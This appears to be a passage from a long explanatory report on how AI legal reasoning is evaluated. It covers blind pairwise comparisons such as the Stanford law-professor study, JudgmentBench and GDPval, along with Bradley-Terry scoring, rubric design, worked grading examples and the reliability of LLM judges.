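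Arbel and Hoffman used changes of this kind to test whether the models were reading the contracts. They rewrote each contract to favour the other side and kept the questions the same. Accuracy fell from 88% to 60%, as they had expected if the models' predictions depended on the text. When they gave the models only each contract's title, accuracy fell to 68%. It dropped almost to chance in the rapper's case but did not fall at all in the other two, where the models could apparently answer correctly from general knowledge of similar deals.

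In a further test on 145 agreements, the researchers described a dispute and asked whether party A should win, then asked in a separate session whether party B should. The answers were consistent about 85% of the time. If exactly one party should win each dispute, at least one of the two answers was wrong in the other 15%, so at least 7.5% of all the answers were wrong. Anyone can calculate this minimum without knowing who should have won any of the disputes.

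Consistency is necessary because contradictory answers can't both be right. It isn't sufficient, because a model can make the same mistake every time. Another of the three original contracts was between a bottle manufacturer and a tea company, and its hidden clause let the manufacturer charge for unused bottles made in response to a forecast. In 84 runs, the models correctly answered that the tea company had to pay. Arbel and Hoffman then asked what price the manufacturer could charge. All 84 answers were wrong, but 81 of them gave the same price, the one listed in the contract, so a test of consistency alone would have rated them very highly.

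### Leaving out a decisive fact

If a question lacks a fact that determines the answer, the right response is usually to ask for it. SG-LegalClarify, a benchmark that Scale AI and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released in November 2026, tests whether models do this. *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) gives the example of a driver who asks what penalty to expect for speeding on an expressway. The answer depends on the type of vehicle, its speed and the driver's existing demerit points.

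Legal professionals wrote 1,100 questions about Singapore law and deliberately left necessary facts out of 760 of them. Each of the 760 also has a complete version, which makes 1,860 scenarios in all. The model can question a simulated user who knows the missing facts. Because the legal professionals removed those facts, they know what a good lawyer would ask.

Without web search, the 19 models asked no clarifying question in about 39% of the scenarios with missing facts and asked unnecessary questions in about 28% of the complete scenarios. These two rates, like false accepts and false rejects, are hard to interpret separately.

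Sehwag also reports on trials with web search in which the models had asked for every missing fact. They still reached the correct legal conclusion in only 55.6% of these, a wrong one in 32.1%, and none in 12.3%. The grading here is less mechanical, because a panel of three language models marks the answers against 12,546 expert-written criteria.

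## What do experts' blind comparisons show?

A program can check the dates and citations in the memo about Carter's invoices, but a lawyer has to judge whether the advice to sue is good. Marks are an unreliable record of that judgement, partly because some graders are stricter than others, as Hufeld's experiment showed. An evaluator can avoid this problem by asking a lawyer which of two memos is better, a method called pairwise comparison. A strict lawyer and a lenient one may choose the same memo even if they would give it very different marks.

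The comparison is blind if the judges don't know who or what wrote each memo. This matters because authorship labels can affect ratings, as *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024) found. Lawyers and law students in that study rated a longer and a shorter version of a document acknowledging a debt. They generally preferred the longer version, but when it was labelled as AI-written they rated it below a shorter version labelled as human-written.

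### From choices to scores

The psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out the theory in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He assumed that the impression an item makes on a judge varies around a fixed value from one occasion to the next. A judge will sometimes choose the worse of two items, more often when they are close in quality. The share of judges who choose A over B therefore indicates how far apart A and B are. Thurstone also observed that people distinguish two things more reliably than they rate one alone.

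Many AI evaluations use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a quality score, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their scores, a and b:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

If the scores are equal, A's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%. If A wins 75% of the time, then 1 + e^−(a − b) must equal 1 / 0.75, or 4/3, so e^−(a − b) is 1/3 and a − b is ln 3, about 1.1. The gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of A's odds of winning, which here are three to one.

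If B also beats C 75% of the time, the gap between A and C is 2 × ln 3, or ln 9. That gives odds of nine to one, so the model predicts that A will beat C 90% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. This saves a lot of work, because 40 outputs make 780 possible pairs. Software finds the scores that make the observed choices most probable. The scores also depend on the strength of the opponents, so a competitor that wins 60% of its comparisons against strong opponents can rank above one that wins 70% against weak ones.

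The model assumes that quality lies on a single scale. If most judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. The scores also have no natural zero, because adding 10 to all of them leaves every prediction the same.

### Law professors compare answers

In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) used blind comparisons to test whether AI could answer students' questions about contract law. Sixteen professors from fourteen US law schools, who all taught from the same casebook, took part. Each submitted eight questions of the kind students ask after class. The researchers chose 40 of these, ten each on particular cases or statutes, legal doctrine, hypothetical disputes and policy.

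In one hypothetical, a seller offers a signed poster for $20 but says the buyer can accept only by having "Contracts Are Cool" written in the sky over the city. The buyer accepts by telegram instead, and the student asks whether they have a contract. One of the policy questions is why the law disfavours punitive damages in contract cases.

Each professor answered ten questions that other professors had written. To imitate a conversation after class, the researchers asked them to spend no more than three minutes writing each answer and to avoid research. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40 questions. NotebookLM could consult the casebook.

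The professors then compared pairs of answers side by side, in random positions, and chose the one in each pair they would rather give to a student. They could not declare a tie and never saw their own answers. They could flag one or both answers as harmful to learning. In Stanford Law School's *When AI Outperforms Law Professors*, a podcast interview, the study's leader Julian Nyarko says the team sometimes lightly edited the AI answers beforehand to remove statements such as "I am just an LLM".

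The professors made 2,918 comparisons, some of which were between the two AI systems. AI answers won 75.33% of the comparisons with a professor's answer.

| Source of the answers | Share of human-against-AI comparisons won | Flagged as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.92% | 3.41% |
| NotebookLM | 74.75% | 3.64% |
| Professors, overall | 24.67% | 12.06% |
| Professors, lowest to highest | 2.96% to 51.15% | 1.00% to 39.75% |

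All sixteen professors preferred the AI answers overall, and even the one who chose them least often did so 56% of the time. The advantage hardly varied between types of question. Gemini won 74.24% of its comparisons on hypotheticals and 77.17% on questions about cases and statutes.

The Bradley-Terry scores put Gemini first, the best professor second and NotebookLM third, but the Bradley-Terry model fits the results only roughly. Gemini won 59.64% of its comparisons with NotebookLM and 75.92% of those with the professors. If the professors were a single opponent, the model would predict from these two rates that NotebookLM beats them 68% of the time, but it won 74.75%. Some of the difference may arise because the professors varied so much in strength.

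### Whether the professors shared a standard

Sarath Sanga, a co-author at Yale, concludes in Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* that AI can meet "the latent professional standard" by which lawyers judge each other's arguments. His conclusion holds only if the professors applied a common standard. Salinas and colleagues argue that they did, because the professors agreed with each other more often than AI's win rate alone would require.

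This test is weak because, with the researchers' formulas, the observed agreement can never fall below the minimum. Comparing the agreement with chance is more informative. Two judges who each independently chose the AI answer 75% of the time would agree on 62.5% of pairs. The professors agreed on about 77% of pairs for policy questions, 68% for cases and statutes, and 65% for the other two types. If AI's win rate on these pairs was also about 75%, the evidence for a shared standard is good for policy questions and slight for the rest.

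The professors were more likely to choose a colleague's answer over an AI's when other judges had rated that colleague's answer highly, which also supports the idea of a shared standard.

### Length and style in the Stanford study

The professors may simply have preferred longer or more polished answers. Salinas and colleagues told both systems to write 50 to 108 words, ideally about 90. The middle half of the professors' own sample answers fell in that range. The systems could use up to 155 words if a question needed it, so competing answers could still differ in length.

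The researchers therefore measured seven features of each answer, including its length, readability and confidence of tone, and estimated how much each affected the choices. Length was the strongest predictor. They estimated that if two answers were otherwise alike, experts would choose the longer one about 65% of the time when it was longer by one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale. A confident tone made no significant difference, and answers that were easier to read did slightly worse.

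They then predicted the results from these seven features alone. AI answers consistently won more often than predicted, so the features explain only part of their advantage. The rest could come from better content or unmeasured aspects of style. Nyarko's impression is that the AI answers were often more complete and covered unusual cases and exceptions, while the professors tended to get straight to the point.

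To include newer models, the researchers had a language model, Llama-4 Maverick, judge another 42,652 comparisons. They first checked that it agreed with the majority of the professors about as often as the most typical professor did. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first, and every AI system beat the professors' average, though a model judge has its own biases.

### From office hours to legal practice

The study is good evidence that professors prefer AI's short answers to those a colleague writes in three minutes. The result could be different in legal practice, where a lawyer can spend hours on research and write a more complete answer than three minutes allows. Most of the students' questions also named the legal issue, but a client brings a folder of documents and may not know which fact matters, as with Carter's $500 payment.

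Only 16 of the 60 invited professors took part. Professors at the top fourteen law schools made up 38% of the participants, compared with 22% of those invited. The study did not measure whether students learned more from the AI answers, and Nyarko says the team is not advocating wholesale adoption of AI tutors.

Wally Boston's commentary *The Uncomfortable Lesson of “Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers”* raises a different worry. Some of the best law teaching challenges the usual view of a doctrine, but a model that reliably gives the profession's middle view could win most comparisons while making legal thinking more uniform.

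### Comparing choices with rubrics

The Stanford study had no independent right answer to check the professors' choices against. For JudgmentBench, Yang and colleagues tried to create one by having a model write legal documents at three intended levels of quality. They could then test whether lawyers recovered the intended order more often by choosing between documents or by scoring them against a rubric.

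The 30 tasks came from a collection by Harvey, a legal AI company. One is to rewrite an indemnification clause so that it favours the client, and another is to write questions for potential jurors. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 50 versions of each document at each of three quality levels. The prompts differed only in the requested quality, which was "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six dimensions, including depth of analysis, precision and completeness.

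The differences between levels were meant to be subtle. GPT-5.4 chose the document with the higher intended quality in 69 of 100 pairs of excellent and good documents, and in 67 of 100 pairs of good and intermediate ones. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience considered the variation realistic for junior lawyers' work.

Fifty-one lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, then judged the documents. Eleven worked at two large law firms, and the data company Snorkel AI recruited the other 40. For each task, a lawyer received one document from each level and either scored all three with a rubric that experts had written or compared the three possible pairs. The lawyers alternated between the two methods from task to task and produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise choices.

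| | Pairwise choices | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers' judgements | .908 | .150 |
| Single comparisons that match the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The first row uses Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two rankings. With three levels, it is 1 if the order is right, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped, and −1 if the order is reversed. Random orders average 0, so the pooled rubric scores were little better than chance.

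### Why the single judgements were so much closer

The gap is much smaller in the second row because pooling magnifies a small advantage. On average, 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each independently has a 66.9% chance of matching the intended order, the majority will match it about 93% of the time, compared with only 64% if each has a 54.2% chance.

This calculation is a simplification, because the researchers averaged the rubric scores instead of counting votes. But the results are similar. The pooled choices put two levels in the intended order on 83% to 97% of tasks, depending on the levels compared, while the pooled rubric scores did so on 53% to 60%. The lawyers' choices also look independent, since two lawyers favoured the same level 55.3% of the time, close to the 55.7% expected from independent judges with a 66.9% success rate.

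A developer who can collect hundreds of choices to compare two models can rely on the pooled result. But someone who asks one lawyer to choose between two drafts can expect the choice to depart from the intended order about a third of the time. Different lawyers mostly saw different documents from the same level, so the .908 shows how well their choices ranked the levels, not individual documents.

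Yang and colleagues point out that more lawyers would not necessarily improve the rubric results. With enough lawyers, the average score would reliably reflect what the rubric rewards, but that may not be what the prompts varied. About three-quarters of the time, documents from different levels received the same points on a given criterion. When the points differed, the document with the higher intended quality scored higher only slightly more often than it scored lower. For example, excellent documents received more points than good ones in 13.3% of comparisons between the two and fewer in 11.1%.

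The researchers checked some possible explanations for the gap. The scores did not bunch at the top of the scale, and removing the penalties for errors made little difference. In five rubrics they examined closely, 80% of the criteria concerned the six dimensions, but most of those were about completeness. Better rubrics might have narrowed the gap, so the study does not show that rubrics in general are this weak.

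### How much of the preference went with length?

Choosing the longer document in each pair would have been more accurate than both methods, because the longer document had the higher intended quality in 99.3% of pairs. Excellent documents were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones. The lawyers may therefore have recognised better analysis or just preferred longer documents.

Yang and colleagues investigated this by reversing the lengths. They kept each excellent document and had Claude rewrite the lower-quality one in the pair so that it was longer by the same number of words it had been shorter. For example, if the excellent document had 2,000 words and the intermediate one had 1,200, the new intermediate document would have about 2,800. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged 300 of the new pairs. They chose the excellent document 43.7% of the time, compared with 70.3%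 before the change.

The researchers separate the effect of length, L, from the effect of everything else, Q. They assume that being longer had helped the excellent document exactly as much as being shorter now hurt it:

50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2L = 26.6, so L is 13.3 percentage points and Q is 7.0. The original advantage over chance was 20.3 points, of which 13.3, or about 66%, were associated with length. If both documents had been the same length, the excellent one would have won 57% of the time.

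The 66% is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 44% to 94%. It also may not measure bias, because a longer legal document may deal with more exceptions and risks, which a lawyer has good reason to value. The rewritten documents may also have gained useful analysis. In the original pairs, however, the size of the gap in length made little difference. The lawyers chose the document with the higher intended quality 64.0% of the time when the gap was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest. This suggests that they responded more to which document was longer than to how much longer it was.

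Lawyers with at least 20 years in practice matched the intended order in 55.7% of their choices, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. This does not prove that senior lawyers are worse judges, because the intended order reflects only the instructions in the prompts. Senior lawyers may have been less impressed by length, or valued something the prompts did not vary.

### Comparisons across 44 occupations

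OpenAI's benchmark GDPval applies blind comparison to professional work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. One accountancy task concerns the profit and loss of a music tour. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) puts the total at 1,320 tasks, of which OpenAI has released 220. Judges compare the AI's work with a professional's, and the AI's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties.

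GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% on GDPval in December 2025. In April 2026, OpenAI reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. SiliconANGLE (2026) described GPT-5.5's score as a record. OpenAI's later announcement of GPT-6 Astra included no GDPval score, as EconoTimes reported in October 2026.

Ties count in the AI's favour, so an AI whose work was as good as the professional's would score above 50% if judges declared any ties. If they declared a tie in 20% of comparisons, for example, each side would win 40% and the AI would score 60%. A score of 84.9% means that the professional's work won only 15.1% of the time.

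Artificial Analysis (2026) reports results from an adapted version, GDPval-AA, in Elo points, which work like Bradley-Terry scores in different units. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, this means GPT-6 Astra would lose about 56% of direct comparisons. It took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may have scored lower partly because it did less work.

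Scores from different versions of GDPval aren't interchangeable, because the judges may differ. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the energy AI uses for such work, replaced the expert judges with a language model. It tested three models as judges, and each pair gave the same verdict on only 72% to 77% of comparisons.

### What a preference leaves out

When an expert chooses between two memos, the choice alone doesn't show the reasons for it. One lawyer may prefer a memo for its advice and another for its clear prose, but both choices count the same. A developer whose model loses 60% of its comparisons knows that something is wrong but not what to fix. Yang and colleagues note that a rubric keeps a separate result for each criterion, and that other people can inspect these results.

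If experts don't give reasons for their preferences, it is also hard to tell a difference in quality from a difference of opinion. Suppose 60% of lawyers prefer a memo that advises suing Carter, 40% prefer one that advises accepting instalments, and both are defensible. The Bradley-Terry gap is ln 1.5, about 0.4, in favour of suing. The gap would be the same if both memos gave the same advice and 60% of lawyers preferred one because it was slightly better written.

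Comparisons also measure only relative quality, so if every model improved by the same amount, the gaps between their scores would stay the same. Including human work makes the results easier to interpret, but also makes them depend on how good that work is. Salinas and colleagues acknowledge that the professors may have considered some of the winning AI answers merely "good enough".

The most serious problem arises when both outputs are bad. Suppose Carter's $500 was for a different debt, so the time to sue has run out, but both memos advise suing. A lawyer who has to choose will probably pick the clearer one, which raises its score even though its advice is wrong. Evaluators can reduce this risk by also asking whether each output is acceptable on its own. The Stanford study's harm flag worked this way, since a professor could choose one answer and still flag both.

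## Can a written rubric take the place of a test suite?

A lawyer who compares two bad memos still has to pick one. With a rubric, the lawyer can fail both, because someone has written down in advance what an acceptable memo must contain. A criterion such as "Gives the last day to file" checks one property of a memo, much as a test checks one behaviour of a function, and the whole rubric corresponds to the test suite.

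A rubric and a test suite can both omit something important or demand something unnecessary. But a computer can check whether a function returns the expected date and reach the same verdict every time, while a criterion such as "explains why the payment matters" needs a reader's judgement, and two readers may disagree. A rubric can therefore give a wrong verdict even when its criteria are right, because the grader may misjudge whether an answer meets them.

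### Grading the same patches both ways

Evaluators can compare rubrics with tests directly on code by grading the same patch both ways. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. For each task, an AI agent read the issue and the unrepaired code and wrote about ten yes-or-no criteria. The agent knew how many lines the gold patch changed but did not see the patch itself. A language model then checked 7,291 patches from fifteen systems against the criteria without running any code.

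Patches that passed the tests averaged 0.84 out of 1 on the rubric, and those that failed averaged 0.51. Between a passing and a failing patch for the same task, the passing one scored higher about 83% of the time, counting ties as half. However, 17.9% of failing patches scored at least as high as the average passing patch, and 7.8% of passing patches scored no higher than the average failing one.

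These figures reflect more than rubric error. Some of the tests are wrong, and a patch that meets nine of ten requirements may deserve a high score even though it fails the tests. Rubrics did better at comparing whole systems. Gerek and colleagues ranked the fifteen systems by the rubric scores of their failing patches alone, and this ranking correlated .97 with the ranking by tests passed.

The choice of criteria affected scores more than the judging did. Scores varied about four times as much when the agent wrote a new rubric for the same task as when the model judged the same patches again with the old one. Rubrics are attractive because they are cheap, typically costing 25 cents to write and half a cent to apply to each patch, and they don't require getting the project running.

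### Two answers about Carter's payment

An invented example shows how a rubric can go wrong. Carter owed a client $4,200 on an invoice due on 3 June 2019. On 14 March 2022 he sent $500 with a note reading "This settles the matter." In January 2026, the client asks whether it is too late to sue. The law allows six years from the due date, and a part payment restarts that period if it acknowledges that the debtor still owes the rest.

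According to one answer, the client can still sue. The payment restarted the six-year limit, so the last day to file is 14 March 2028.

The other answer is no. Carter denied in his note that he owed anything more, so his payment did not restart the six years, which ran out on 3 June 2025. The client should check the payment records for any message in which Carter accepted the balance.

The rubric's author was thinking of the usual case, in which a part payment restarts the period.

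| Criterion | Points | "Yes" answer | "No" answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the six-year limit | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mentions the 2022 payment | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Concludes that the payment restarted the six years | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Gives 14 March 2028 as the last day to file | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Tells the client to check the records of the payment | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Penalty: gives 3 June 2025 as the last day to file | −4 | 0 | −4 |
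| Total | out of 10 | 9 | 1 |

The "no" answer is defensible, and many lawyers would prefer it because the "yes" answer ignores the note. Yet it loses nine points solely for rejecting the payment's effect. The rubric's author meant the penalty for answers that overlook the payment, and did not foresee one that considered the payment and decided against its effect.

Nagl recommends giving credit for the argument whatever its conclusion. The author could award the three points for deciding whether the payment acknowledged the debt and giving a reason based on the note. The next two would be for a deadline that follows from that decision. The penalty would apply only to answers that overlook the payment. The "yes" answer now gets 6 points and the "no" answer gets 10. An answer that explained why the payment counted despite the note could also get 10.

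The author could write the better criteria only after realising that the note mattered, so Nagl wants answers that take an unforeseen path to go to a human examiner. If the examiner then changes the rubric, every answer graded under the old version needs regrading.

### What the criteria should look like

A general criterion such as "applies the law correctly" suits any legal question, but graders have to work out for themselves what is correct for each question. A task-specific criterion states this in advance, but may state it wrongly. Nagl reports that human graders agree most when rubrics are task-specific and come with sample answers or training.

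*ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) uses one rubric for all tasks of the same type. Its rubric for summaries of lawsuits has 26 items, such as the legal basis of the claim and the remedy sought, and a reference summary supplies the right content for each case. Experts spent more than 10 hours on the rubric, but it is used for 100 cases.

Graders also agree more when they answer yes or no than when they award partial credit. Some of this agreement comes from discarding information, because a muddled explanation and an excellent one can both get a yes. A yes-or-no criterion has to cover only one requirement. *LexRubric*, a set of rubrics for Chinese legal questions, has separate criteria for citing a provision, identifying its conditions and applying it to the facts (*LexRubric*, 2026). If one criterion covered all three, neither yes nor no would be accurate for an answer that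 did only two.

Rubric writers also have to consider how a bad answer could meet their criteria. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a benchmark of professional spreadsheet tasks, often pairs a criterion that requires every correct item with one that forbids any others. Without the second criterion, a model asked which tenancies in a workbook meet some condition could satisfy the first by listing every tenancy. An empty answer avoids every forbidden error, so each rubric also includes something the answer must do.

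### Adding points or requiring everything

If a rubric adds up points, an answer can offset a serious failure with points from other criteria. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 expert-written rubrics, half from GDPval and half from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. A language model played five experts, who voted on whether each criterion was essential. On average, an answer that failed only the essential criterion with the fewest points would still keep 95% of its score.

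The researchers could compare points with votes in 48 rubrics. In 10 of these, the criteria that the panel voted less essential tended to carry more points. The panel was simulated, so this shows that a model disagreed with the people who wrote the rubrics, who may have had good reasons for their weights.

*KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of office work, gives zero to any answer that misses a mandatory criterion, much as FrontierCode does with its blockers. An answer that meets every mandatory criterion gets 0.40, plus up to 0.60 for optional criteria. The argument for giving zero is that a contract review that misses the liability clause leaves the client exposed, however well it is formatted.

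A stricter rule passes an answer only if it meets every criterion. *GDP.xlsx* ranks models this way, and so does *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, which withholds a pass even if the judge merely finds one criterion ambiguous. Small failure rates then add up quickly. If a model meets each of ten criteria 95% of the time, and its failures are independent, it meets all ten with probability

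0.95^10 = 0.60

The rubrics in *GDP.xlsx* have between 3 and 30 criteria. If a model meets each criterion 95% of the time and its failures are independent, it would meet all the criteria 86% of the time when there are 3 and 21% of the time when there are 30. Its score therefore depends heavily on how finely the rubric's author divides the task. In practice, failures often occur together, because one misread fact can make a model fail several criteria. The pass rate is then higher than this calculation suggests, though it can't exceed 95%.

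Graders' mistakes compound in the same way. If a grader wrongly fails 5% of the criteria that an answer meets, a perfect answer to a ten-item rubric will be rejected 40% of the time. In Gerek and colleagues' results, gold patches scored 0.81 on average, but only 59 of the 500 met every criterion, so requiring all of them to be met would have rejected 88% of the fixes that the projects had merged. Some rubrics may have been too strict, some fixes may have had real faults, and the judge may have made mistakes, but the scores alone aren't enough to separate these causes.

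### How professionals wrote 19,356 criteria

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) used weighted points on a large scale. For it, 182 professionals wrote 500 legal and 600 financial tasks based on their own work or on questions from clients. The lawyers had law degrees, and the finance experts had a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years' experience.

For each task, the author wrote 10 to 30 yes-or-no criteria. The author assigned each criterion one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a weight between −10 and +10. Another expert reviewed and edited the result. An answer's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria that apply to it, including penalties, divided by the sum of the positive weights. The rubric for Carter's payment uses the same formula.

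In one legal task, a lawyer wants a defence strategy for a client charged with felony wiretapping. The client used a phone to record a New Hampshire police officer searching the client's house without a warrant, and prosecutors brought the charge because the video has sound. An answer earns 10 points for citing *Glik v. Cunniffe*, a federal appeal decision on recording the police, and loses points for suggesting defences such as the right to a speedy trial.

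Authors were instructed not to repeat criteria, but some criteria in this rubric overlap. Three criteria worth 8 points each concern whether the officer could expect privacy in the driveway, in the house, or in both under the consent rule. An answer that argued this well could earn 24 points for what is largely one argument.

In November 2025, the best models scored 0.51 on finance and 0.50 on law. On the harder half of each set, where models had done worst, the best scores were 0.39 and 0.37. These models are now a year old. A score of 0.50 means a model earned half the available points after penalties, not that half its answers were good enough to use.

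Other experts then checked the criteria and accepted 93.9% of them as accurate, well constructed and relevant. They judged only the criteria on the list, so this figure doesn't measure what was left out. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) reports errors in the expert rubrics for 3 of 45 financial questions. The rubric for a question about the restaurant chain Shake Shack included changes in opening and administrative costs in a measure of profit that excludes both, so a correct answer would have lost credit.

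Experts disagreed more about whether an answer met the criteria. Two experts independently checked answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks, and their kappa was .589, which is "moderate" on Bland's scales. Akyürek and colleagues had asked for objective criteria that most readers would agree on, so yes-or-no criteria evidently still require judgement.

### Rubrics from court judgments

A court's judgment already lists the issues that mattered in a case, so researchers can turn it into a rubric. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) does this with 24,406 Korean civil and administrative judgments. A language model extracted the facts and arranged the parties' arguments and the court's conclusions in a tree. The researchers corrected the 300 test cases in the resulting dataset, LEGIT, by hand.

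In one case, the beneficiaries of a dead man's insurance policy are suing the insurer. The claim for payment is at the top of the tree. Below it is the issue of whether the death was an insured accident, which depends on whether it was sudden, fortuitous and external. Choking would count as external, but a death caused by an existing illness would not.

A model receives the facts and the claim, and must predict the court's order and discuss the issues. It gets 5 points for predicting the order correctly, up to 2 for mentioning the issues, and up to 3 for reaching the court's conclusions on them. With four issues below the claim, each is worth 0.5 points for a mention and another 0.75 for the right conclusion.

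Seven lawyers, in two groups that could not communicate, used these rubrics to grade answers to 44 cases containing 300 issues. Krippendorff's alpha between the groups' scores was .87, which is high for legal grading, but the design made agreement easier. The researchers had excluded cases that depend on a judge's discretion, such as how much compensation to award. Half of each score also depends on whether the predicted order matches the real one, which is easier to check than the quality of an argument. The result shows that lawyers can apply a detailed rubric consistently when the law determines the outcome, but the study did not test how consistently they would grade advice about whether to sue Carter.

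### Counting a mistake once

One mistake can lead to others and lose an answer most of its points. In the insurance case, the court dismissed the claim, but OpenAI's model o3 wrongly concluded that the man had choked. An answer that makes this mistake but otherwise reasons correctly will conclude that the cause of death was external, that the death was therefore an insured accident, and that the insurer must pay. With four issues, it scores 2 points for mentioning them all and 1.5 for the two correct conclusions, a total of 3.5 out of 10.

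This is reasonable if the score is meant to show how well a model predicts court orders. As a measure of reasoning, however, the score counts the same mistake three times, which German examination law forbids. Nagl explains that examiners must not penalise a follow-on error again, just as they must not mark a defensible solution as wrong. A follow-on error is a step that is wrong or open to criticism only because of an earlier decision. Examiners may still decide how much weight to give the follow-on error.

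Nagl works through an exam in which the answer to question A determines whether question B arises. For example, A might be whether two people made a contract, and B whether one of them broke it. The rubric gives 4 points for A and 6 for B.

- A candidate argues defensibly that there was no contract. Step B does not arise, and the candidate should neither earn nor lose points for it. If the exam also asks for an auxiliary opinion, which covers the remaining questions in case the examiner disagrees, the candidate still has to answer B.
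- A candidate wrongly denies that there was a contract. The examiner judges what follows against the candidate's own decision. If the candidate goes on to discuss B and makes a new mistake there, that one counts separately.

A grader who sees only that B is missing can't tell these candidates apart, so the rubric has to record why B is missing. If B is marked "not applicable", the examiner still has to decide the total. If it stays at 10, the candidate with the defensible answer can get at most 4, but if it drops to 4, that candidate can get full marks for much less work. Nagl's solution is to give each defensible path its own steps, with comparable chances to earn points, but the examiner has to decide what is comparable.

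Other rubrics treat later steps differently. An analyst who reviewed two sets of expert finance rubrics for *FinAutoRubric* noted that neither gave credit for a later step calculated correctly from an earlier wrong figure. For example, a model that misreads revenue of $100 million as $110 million and then correctly takes 20% of it gets $22 million instead of $20 million, and loses the points for both steps. Some criteria in *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal practice, award points for steps only if they come in a set order, because the order is part of the reasoning being tested.

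### Reasons that someone can contest

Nagl's main argument for rubrics is that other people can check the grading. They can examine the standard, how the grader applied it to each answer, and the final decision. German law entitles candidates to the essential reasons for a grade, though not to a justification of every point. A candidate who got 1 out of 10 for the answer about Carter could see which criteria they had lost points on and reply that the note justified the conclusion. Pairwise choices worked better than rubric scores in JudgmentBench, but a choice without reasons would not show this candidate what to dispute.

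Writing rubrics takes considerable expert work. Nagl reports that each task in *PLawBench*, including its rubric, took an expert about three hours. Even with a shared rubric, graders differ in strictness and interpret the same criterion differently.

Nagl also accepts that some qualities, such as persuasiveness, may not fit any list. Some German graders keep a pool of points for their overall impression, but nobody can check how they award these points, which bring back the variation the rubric was meant to remove. Nagl suggests limiting them to perhaps a tenth of the total and requiring a written reason for awarding them, such as a sound solution the rubric's author had not foreseen.

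## Can a language model do the grading?

Someone still has to apply the rubric, and few developers can pay lawyers to check thousands of criteria every time a new model comes out. Most benchmarks use another language model instead, known as an LLM judge. FrontierCode uses one to assess how well code is written, and LeMAJ uses one to check statements about contracts. The scores depend on the accuracy of the judge's verdicts, so researchers test judges, usually by comparing their verdicts with those of human experts.

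### What the judge receives

In the simplest set-up, the judge receives only a question and the answer to be marked, so it must work out for itself what a good answer contains. According to research in Nagl's survey, judges without a reference answer agree with experts only on questions they could have answered themselves. If a judge could not have stated that a part payment can restart the time limit for suing Carter, it will not detect that a memo leaves this out. When open-weight models graded German criminal-law exams without a sample solution or a marking scheme, their marks barely correlated with those of human graders.

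An evaluator can supply the missing knowledge as a reference answer, a rubric or both. In another experiment that Nagl describes, GPT-5 graded German students' law scripts with and without this help. The researchers measured its agreement with human graders using a weighted kappa, which penalises large differences between marks more than small ones. With both a sample solution and a marking scheme, agreement rose from .31 to .60 in criminal law and from .58 to .91 in public law. The marking scheme helped more than the sample solution. But the public-law set had only 16 scripts, and the same additions lowered agreement for GPT-5.1, a later model.

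A judge can also compare two answers and choose the better one. In JudgmentBench, GPT-5.4's rankings correlated .38 with the lawyers' when it compared pairs and .20 when it used the rubric. On four American law-school exams, however, comparing pairs gave no improvement. There, GPT-5's marks with the professor's rubric already correlated .78 to .93 with the professor's own. Because neither method is best for every task, evaluators need to test the set-up they plan to use.

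### Agreeing with a majority

Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran such a test before using a judge in *Legal Research Bench*. Their benchmark has 413 questions about US law, each with yes-or-no criteria written by practising attorneys. An answer counts as correct only if it meets every criterion and its citations are valid. Three attorneys and three candidate judges checked 341 criteria, taken from 45 answers to 15 questions. The attorneys' majority verdict served as the standard.

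| Grader | Compared with | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Attorneys' majority | 87.4% | .715 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Attorneys' majority | 87.4% | .726 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Attorneys' majority | 86.5% | .708 |
| One attorney | Another attorney | 83.4% | .644 |

The judges appear to do better than the attorneys, but the comparison favours the judges because they are compared with the majority of three attorneys, while each attorney is compared with a single colleague. The majority is usually more accurate than its members, because the other two outvote an attorney who makes a mistake, and this makes it easier to agree with.

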